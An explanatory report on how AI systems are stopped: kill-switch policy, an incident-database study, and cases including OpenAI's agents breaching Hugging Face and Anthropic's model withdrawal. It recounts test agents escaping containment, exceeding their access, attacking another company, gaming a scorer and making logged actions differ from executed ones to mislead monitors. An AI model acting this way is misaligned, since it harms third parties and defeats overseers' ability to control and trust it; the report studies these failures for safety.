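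The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and any that pass will probably go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies can promise more than the law requires, but Perez finds that none of the safety frameworks published by leading developers provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule goes further in practice, but OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it.

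In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle who may stop a running system. The evaluators could still help with evidence, because they might learn of a problem the company prefers not to report.

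### A survey of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

The count probably makes the law look somewhat weaker than it is. The forty documents include private and international ones, some of which were never meant to be binding. Courts and regulators also have general powers that don't mention AI, such as the FAA's power to ground aircraft with automated systems. But these facts do less to explain the missing instructions. Even where the law requires a way to stop an agent, a company has to work out for itself how to use it.

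### Should a government be able to order a halt?

Supporters of outside oversight argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own systems. In Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu says that AI companies have no legal duty even to maintain a way to shut down their systems. A company that loses revenue whenever it stops a system also has a reason to wait for more evidence than the public would want.

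Laws in other industries already give officials powers to stop dangerous operations, though some are stronger than others. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable. EU countries must prohibit the use of a chemical plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

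Another argument for giving governments a dedicated power to stop AI systems is that they will otherwise use a less suitable one. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive against two Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them for all users. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

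Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough. He told Reason magazine that they are more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also fears that companies would do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports his point about speed. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, no official could have known which company to send an order to.

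A government halt can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A court blocked it because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the department issued a second moratorium with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

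These objections apply most to an order that shuts down a whole model at short notice, and less to a requirement that companies maintain a working shutdown mechanism, which is useful even if no official ever orders its use. An official order is better suited to a danger that lasts for days and comes from a known system whose developer won't act. Only the companies involved are likely to be fast enough in the first minutes of an incident.

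Graduated orders also fit the stopping threshold. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on would be very disruptive, so it requires strong evidence. Disabling one capability is much less disruptive, so officials can justify it with weaker evidence. Officials will still need reliable information about the model. California's proposal would require licensed auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings. An employee of METR, which audits AI developers, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The experts therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

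The invoice company is too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover, but the Act might cover its model provider. An order against the provider could halt the invoice agent in the middle of a payment run, even if the agent had done nothing wrong and nobody at the company had decided to stop it. The clerk would then need the list of urgent suppliers, just as after a fault.

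## What has happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

Courts and government agencies already stop AI systems sometimes. In Perez's study of reported AI incidents, something stopped the system in 241 cases and nothing did in another 972. Courts and agencies accounted for 99 of the 241.

### How often does anything stop a harmful system?

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It collects reports of harm, or near harm, that would not have occurred without an AI system. Perez took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, used 80 of them to develop his questions, and had two AI models answer the questions for the other 1,400. The models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, worked without seeing each other's answers. They answered three main questions:

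1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was incidental, which left 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anything have stopped it? Someone may have had a stop and not used it, a stop may have been possible but missing, or no stop may have been possible even in principle.

Perez finalized the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the full set. When the models disagreed about an agent or a physical injury, he decided the case himself.

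Perez defines a stop strictly. In 2016, a security robot collided with a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, which came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. It is evidently hard to distinguish ending a danger from reacting to a finished harm. If Perez had decided the contested cases the other way, the share with no stop would have risen from 80% to about 86%.

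Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 stops, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical mechanism inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Perez found no case in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, someone could have used an existing way to stop it. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop, or nobody had built the technology to carry it out. For example, courts in the United States used the COMPAS software for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. The table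 shows what was missing for each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern is different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. This includes self-driving cars. Of the 120 incidents with such systems, 38 (32%) ended in a stop, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. In 35 of the other 82, no stop was available, usually because the technology didn't exist. His figures imply that in the remaining 47, somebody had a stop and didn't use it, which would make unused stops more common than missing ones.

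Few of these agents resemble the invoice agent. Of the 30 cases in which the technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Perez found only two systems in the whole set that resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and xAI's Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

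The 80% covers only incidents in the database, so it doesn't show how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. Faults that someone stops early are less likely to enter the database. If the clerk halts the invoice agent after two bad payments, for example, journalists probably won't hear about it. The database includes near misses but doesn't label them, so their number is unknown. It also contains many deepfakes and other public harms, which attract more reports than quieter failures do.

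The coding adds some uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since most answers to the first question were "nothing". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, which suggests that the two models sometimes made the same mistake.

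Perez's conclusion that authority is missing more often than technology is less secure than his finding that few systems were stopped. It depends heavily on his treating deepfakes and similar content as a gap in authority because no law obliged anyone to remove them, although he also records that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. If he reclassified 191 of the 506 authority cases, technology would become the more common gap. That isn't far-fetched, because 493 of the 506 fall in the three categories that contain most of this content.

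### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Perez's data end before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a well-documented case in which people had a way to stop the agents but didn't use it in time. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a closed environment to contain them. The table follows the events in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and focuses on what people noticed and decided.

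| Date | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled later alerts |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents under test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
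| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software repository | Staff took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Staff had blocked the routes they knew about | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
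| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity again | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

Monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The responders worked out that the agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They could have ended the test but let it continue, and OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Stopping the test would have delayed some research but interrupted no customer's work, so by the threshold calculation, weak evidence would have been enough to justify it.

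However, a halt that day would not alone have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs that OpenAI launched after the tests resumed on 7 July. The decision to resume the tests therefore mattered at least as much as the decision not to halt them that day.

On 5 July, staff carried out several steps of a good planned shutdown. They disconnected the repository, preserved its storage and revoked credentials. They then rebuilt the repository and blocked the weakness they had found. But the leaders in charge did not know how significant the message board was, even though the responders had identified it eight days earlier. The first of the new runs started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

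Blocking one route also left the agents' habits unchanged. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. In some training tasks, agents received a reward after using tools or information they weren't supposed to have, which encouraged them to do so again. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs. Because the signs in May were missed, nobody stopped this behaviour, and the model learned from it.

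Stopping AI agents can take hours, even once people want to stop them. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began to halt the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. One group had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the repository. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version. A complete register of running agents would have shortened that search. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

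A better risk assessment might have prevented much of this. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed as intended kept searching for other ways to pass. An assessor who asked what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task might have removed such tasks or limited how long agents could work on them. The assessor could also have asked why supposedly isolated agents shared a repository and a credential.

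Hugging Face's defences worked, though late. The agents had got past many other controls, but they could no longer get in once Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials. One agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

### Two accounts of the same incident

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents gave orders to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

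Wijk and colleagues also found that many of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, less than a day into the attack. All eleven of the main coordinators they identified had stopped by early that day. The researchers don't know why, but think some outside process probably ended the runs. This stop, which may have been accidental, weakened the attack more than anything else did. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on the 13th.

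According to both reports, an internal research model did most of the damage, and impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. The reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not make. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that reason for the attack.

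The accounts also differ on how reliable the records are. OpenAI reports that agents tried to manipulate the record of their tool use, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made a recorded action differ from the one that ran. Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that agents never edited the log afterwards, since a log can accurately record a false result. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Comparing transcripts with network or bank records is still worthwhile, because an agent could deceive a monitor that reads only its transcript this way.

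OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the most important claim for future safety. Wijk and colleagues confirmed much about how the agents behaved, but they did not check this claim. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of their investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

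The later version of the claim is that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is also hard to match with OpenAI's timeline, in which the agents first regained internet access about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. OpenAI may be counting from another escape late on 9 July. If so, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier escape.

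Even if the claim is correct, an earlier alarm helps only if people act on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the breach but let the test continue. OpenAI's newer 30-minute pause rule addresses that failure to act more directly than a faster monitor does.

The investigation has limits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say they found no important redactions beyond those they noted. There were far too many transcripts for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

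### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic completely stopped two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on evidence it disputed. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that passed requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

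On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The stop worked technically, and nothing in Perez's account suggests that either model stayed available to customers. But it cut off more people than the government had asked for, because Anthropic had no way to apply it more narrowly. A company that could switch off access by country, type of customer or capability would have had more choices. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted a milder measure, such as a stricter classifier.

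The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national security finding. It hasn't published the order, so public descriptions of it come from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

If the bypass was narrow, serious misuse was less likely, and if attackers could use other models, withdrawing these two would have prevented less harm. Both points bear on whether the expected harm was large enough to justify the disruption of a halt. The absence of harm is a weaker argument, because a stop is most useful before harm occurs and the model had been public for only three days. Records of how often people had tried the bypass and how often it worked would have helped both sides, as would an agreement before release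 on what evidence would justify a withdrawal.

The government and Anthropic then restored access in stages. Officials had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass before Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez values this sequence because current rules on stopping AI include almost nothing on how to restore a system.

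The new classifier blocked only a known route, as OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July had. Restoring a system in stages partly helps, because developers can delay the next stage if a problem appears among a few users. OpenAI restarted its tests with tens of thousands of agents at once, according to Wijk and colleagues, so it had less chance to notice that its repair had failed.

The timing of a stop also affects how much it disrupts customers. In late June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Such a delay frustrates customers, but it doesn't take away a service they already rely on in their work.

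### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its ordinary automated trading software. The software involved no AI model, but the case is still useful because the program had access to real markets and the fault caused large losses before people could understand it.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. When certain customer orders reached that server, they activated an old function that Knight no longer used. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that the program couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

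Before trading began that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013) summarises the charge as ignoring error messages, but the design was also at fault. Knight hadn't set the emails up as alerts or made anyone responsible for acting on them, and staff did not generally read them as they came in.

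Once trading started, staff looked for the cause while the program kept sending orders. They had a plausible theory that the new code was to blame, so in one attempted repair they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The old function then became active on those servers too, and the losses grew. If staff had halted the router before testing their theory, being wrong would have delayed the repair but caused no further trades.

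Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million, although the losses probably didn't build up evenly. No manager could be expected to investigate and decide in that time, so the halt would have had to be automatic. Knight had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm hadn't connected it to the entry of orders, so crossing a preset limit didn't stop any orders.

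Checking that all eight of Knight's servers had the same code would have taken almost no effort and prevented the fault. If that check had failed, a person assigned to read the emails might have caught the problem before the market opened. If both had failed, an automatic limit would still have contained the loss.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires firms to control the risks of their access to the markets (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers that they need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For the invoice company, the equivalent is a payment program that stops sending money when the agent exceeds its cap, even if no one has read the warning.

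## Do these controls protect value and public trust?

An automatic limit would have saved Knight Capital's shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars. Advocates of controls on AI agents often claim that controls preserve value in this way and let organisations give agents more work. A separate claim is that controls earn the trust of customers and the public. A company can test the claim about value against its own accounts, but trust is harder to assess because it depends on what outsiders believe, and they may be wrong.

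### What the controls are worth

Suppose each invoice the agent pays saves $2 of a clerk's time. Over 100 days it pays 144,000 invoices and saves $288,000. The agent malfunctions on one of those days, and if nobody notices overnight, the company loses $60,000 it can't get back. If staff halt the agent after three alarms in an hour, the loss falls by $49,500 to $10,500.

The same rule also halts an agent that is working properly about 55 times in the 100 days. If a halt costs $400 an hour and staff need half an hour to clear each false alarm, these halts cost $11,000. The company is still $38,500 better off, before paying for the monitor and on-call staff. But if the false alarms take more than two and a quarter hours to clear on average, they cost more than the control saves. A company that buys a faster shutdown system should therefore also work on restarting agents quickly after a false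 alarm.

The extra work may be worth more than the avoided losses. Suppose the company would otherwise run the agent only during an eight-hour working day. Running it around the clock adds 960 invoices a day, worth $192,000 over 100 days, or about five times the $38,500. However, this gain counts as a benefit of the controls only if the company would have kept the agent off at night without them.

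### Brakes and the companies that sell them

Vendors make the same argument with a comparison to cars. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that brakes let a car go faster, though he also warned that a brake doesn't tell the driver when to press it. CrowdStrike's George Kurtz calls security both "the accelerant and the safety net" for adopting technology. The consultancy EY makes a similar case for its "trust layer", which combines monitoring, decision rights and escalation to people. In EY's *Why agentic AI governance needs real-time trust layers*, David Guarrera describes the goal as making things "safe to go faster".

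Several companies now sell an "AI kill switch". *The Agentic Kill Switch* (Shah, 2026) calls Straiker's switch the industry's first and claims it takes agents offline in seconds. For the invoice company, stopping an agent in a few seconds instead of five minutes would save about $500 per fault, so speed alone wouldn't justify a high price.

Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a product that can revoke one agent's access while other agents keep working. It links each action to the person who started it, the agent that carried it out, the agent's apparent intent and the employee accountable for the agent. Staff can restore access afterwards. This precision could save more than speed does, because a company loses less to a false alarm if it stops only one agent. But JetStream infers intent partly from the agent's past actions,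 which may be misleading if an attacker has just hijacked a previously reliable agent.

The vendors profit from each sale, and companies that sell AI models profit if their customers deploy more agents. The invoice company profits only if the switch saves more than it costs. Its suppliers may get none of the savings, even though they have to wait for payment when the agent halts.

### Have companies been waiting for brakes?

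JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, says a main reason companies hold back on AI is that they can't stop one system without affecting others, and that only 17% of organisations run AI at production scale. Other surveys suggest that many companies expand their use of agents without adequate controls.

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. Since April, the share of organisations running more than 150 agents had risen from 7% to 16%, but the share of agents that organisations monitored and secured had risen only from 56% to 57%. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action.

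These companies are expanding their use of AI agents faster without improving their controls. The surveys can't rule out that better controls would lead them to expand even faster. But a vendor that credits its shutdown switch with all the work customers later give their agents is probably including work they would have given them anyway.

Some controls also slow deployment, as their designers intend. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 67.8% of the enterprises in one survey said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. Whether this was a loss depends on what the reviews found. In the same survey, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, so some of the delays may have prevented expensive mistakes.

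### The cost of stopping too much

A stop can also halt work unrelated to the fault, as Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models did in June 2026. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned on 12 November 2026 that the broader the action, the more collateral damage or disruption it may cause. In their examples, a network operator might block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre might cut off one chip or the whole building.

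They still see a use for broad stops. If someone misuses a commercial model, its provider may only need to block that person's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures, and a serious enough incident may justify the disruption they cause. Whoever orders the stop needs to know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify that it worked.

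A company also needs stronger evidence before using a broad stop. Halting the invoice agent costs $400 an hour, so the company should stop it when the chance of a fault exceeds 6.7%. If the only working stop also halts ten other agents, each at the same cost, the total rises to $4,400 an hour and the threshold to 73%. By that calculation, the company should leave the invoice agent running even at a 70% chance of a fault. A narrower stop is therefore valuable even if it is no faster, because staff can use it on weaker evidence.

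Small companies may suffer most when a model is shut down upstream. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says they are more likely to depend on the same few powerful models. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warns that workflows could fail overnight if a model became unavailable. He suggests finding alternative models, but the invoice company would have to test a replacement before trusting it with payments.

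A large organisation can do similar damage to itself by shutting down all its AI systems because of one faulty agent. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, argues that this could do more harm than the incident, because such an organisation may run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services. The article recommends identifying which credentials and network paths each agent can reach, so that staff can revoke access to a single system.

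Some shutdowns may be costly and still miss their target. CSET's executive director, Helen Toner, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction. An American shutdown order would interrupt the companies that obey it without reaching those systems.

Attackers can also target a stop mechanism. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the proposed AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for officials that the US government proposed in the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch interrupts a service. Still, an attacker who stole the signing key for a stop could halt every agent that accepts that key. Giving each system its own key would limit the damage, but staff would have more keys to manage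 in an emergency.

### Staff who work around controls

Controls that slow people down encourage them to bypass those controls. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) describes a survey by Delinea, which sells access-control software. Most employees knew they needed formal approval to connect AI tools to company systems, but 76% had bypassed it at some point. Sixty per cent had felt pressure to use AI tools with sensitive information without knowing whether the rules allowed it.

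Bypassing approval can make an emergency stop less effective, even though it doesn't defeat the stop itself. If an employee connects an agent through a personal work account, the agent won't appear in the company's register, and a command to stop all registered agents won't reach it. The agent's access may also last longer than its task. In the same survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access at the end of a session.

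A written ban does little about this. In the survey, 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access, yet fewer than one in five had detected the latest breach of an agent's intended scope as it happened. The invoice company would do better to release legitimate payments quickly. A manager has little reason to avoid the payment program if a clerk can check a held payment in five minutes, but if the check takes two days, the manager may pay the supplier from another account, where the cap and the check for repeated invoices don't apply.

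### Stock-market circuit breakers

People may also change their behaviour because they expect a stop. The best evidence comes from stock exchanges, many of which use circuit breakers that pause trading after a steep price movement. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends circuit breakers for AI agents too, for serious faults where preventing further damage matters more than avoiding disruption.

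China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. Trading paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and ended for the day if it moved by 7%. Falling prices triggered both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening and said its harm had outweighed its benefits.

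After the pause, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market. Anyone who wanted to sell that day had a reason to hurry, and each sale pushed prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. But the breaker may not have caused most of the selling. China's currency was weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire. Later in January, after the breaker was removed, share prices fell further.

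Studies of other markets disagree about the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that a breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit and make a halt more likely. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices of individual shares in Taiwan rose faster as they approached their upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction. After four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020, an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, though its members had helped run the system they were judging.

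These results suggest that a rush is more likely when people expect to lose access for a long time. The markets differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this, but the invoice company can still allow for it when designing its stops. If staff know that the agent will stay off until morning once payments reach the cap of $180,000 an hour, they may submit their invoices early and push the total over the cap. They have less reason to hurry if they know that the agent will pause for 15 minutes while a clerk pays anything urgent.

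An agent might also rush, as Kimi K3 did in the trials by Biyani and colleagues after a warning about its computing budget. This is a single example, but it is a reason to enforce limits in software without warning the agent that it is near one.

### How quickly can companies stop their agents?

In Gravitee's survey, only 6% of respondents said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Other surveys give very different figures.

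| Survey | Respondents | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders | 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour |
| Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* | Heads of information security | 26% can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes; 55% can do so within hours |
| Survey in SecureWorld | Enterprises using agents | 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes |
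| Kiteworks, in ITPro | 459 security and compliance professionals | 79% have no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time |

Gravitee's 6% and Okta's 26% may differ because respondents had different steps in mind. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke a credential immediately but need longer to end the agent's session. Such a company could truthfully answer "minutes" or "hours", depending on the question. The two surveys also reached different people, and a head of security may know more about the stop procedure than another executive, or have more reason to describe it favourably.

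The sponsors also have an interest in the results, because alarming figures help them find customers. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, Okta sells software for controlling access, and Kiteworks sells data security. The answers may still be true, and 58% of Gravitee's respondents said they had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident. But executives' survey answers are much weaker evidence than stopping times measured in a drill.

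In its *Survey*, Okta asked buyers about Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes for approving and revoking software's access to other systems, and 95% said using it would improve their confidence in deploying AI. The wording favours the protocol, because few people would say a security feature would make them less confident. A more useful study would compare what companies let agents do before and after adopting the protocol.

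### Confidence and reliability

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, whereas trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. A company can win trust with a badge that promises human oversight day and night, even if its night clerk can't stop a payment. Suppliers might trust that company more than one that has rehearsed its emergency shutdown every month and told nobody, although the second is more trustworthy.

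Organisations also misjudge their own controls. In a survey reported by Delinea (2026), 95% of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit. Yet 26% had problems that auditors found again in consecutive years, and 25% had problems that stayed open for three years or more. Between April and October 2026, the share of Gravitee's respondents who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%, although monitoring barely changed. The July attack on Hugging Face may have made respondents more realistic.

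The evidence people need depends on what they have to decide. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tools that people consult case by case from systems such as self-driving cars, which they have to accept or reject as a whole. The invoice company's clerk can judge each payment separately, but a supplier deciding whether to do business with a company that pays through an agent needs evidence about the whole system.

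### Polls and experiments

The public favours more control over AI in general. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a 2023 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, which surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if there were safeguards such as reliability monitoring and independent review.

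Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and KPMG sells assurance services. The surveys also provide little evidence about support for shutdown powers, since someone can want stricter rules and still fear losing a service they use at work. People who say they would trust a system more may not behave differently when they use one.

In an experiment published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect algorithm. People were much more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and allowing small adjustments increased use almost as much as allowing large ones. This supports the vendors' claim that control encourages use, but it also suggests that a company could attract users with a control too weak to correct a serious mistake. The task was forecasting, so the result may not apply to an emergency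 stop for an agent that spends money.

People who trust an AI system don't necessarily stop checking it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants could delegate a task fully, check the AI's work or reject its help. They rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Higher trust generally went with more delegation (correlation 0.52), and participants delegated fully in only three of the 175 trials with ratings of 2 or lower. But they still checked the work or refused the help in 172 (79.3%) of the 217 trials with ratings of 3 or 4.

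The result suggests that a company can't treat customers' requests for oversight as a sign of distrust. It doesn't show that the chance to check made participants trust the AI more, because the study compared levels of trust rather than people with and without that chance. To test the claim about agents, researchers could give some users a working stop control, others one that does nothing, and the rest none. If the useless control raised trust as much as the working one, trust would be a poor measure of safety.

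### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, objects that oversight can win trust for systems that people can't effectively oversee. He examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Perez cites. Some restrict decisions made entirely by computer, some stress that officials may overrule an algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All three approaches depend on people noticing when the algorithm is wrong.

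Green finds that people generally can't oversee algorithms reliably. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it, and can let the agency and its vendor blame the official who used it. Adam Thierer told Reason of a similar fear, that a kill switch law would create a "false baseline of safety", but he uses it to argue against regulation, while Green wants stricter conditions.

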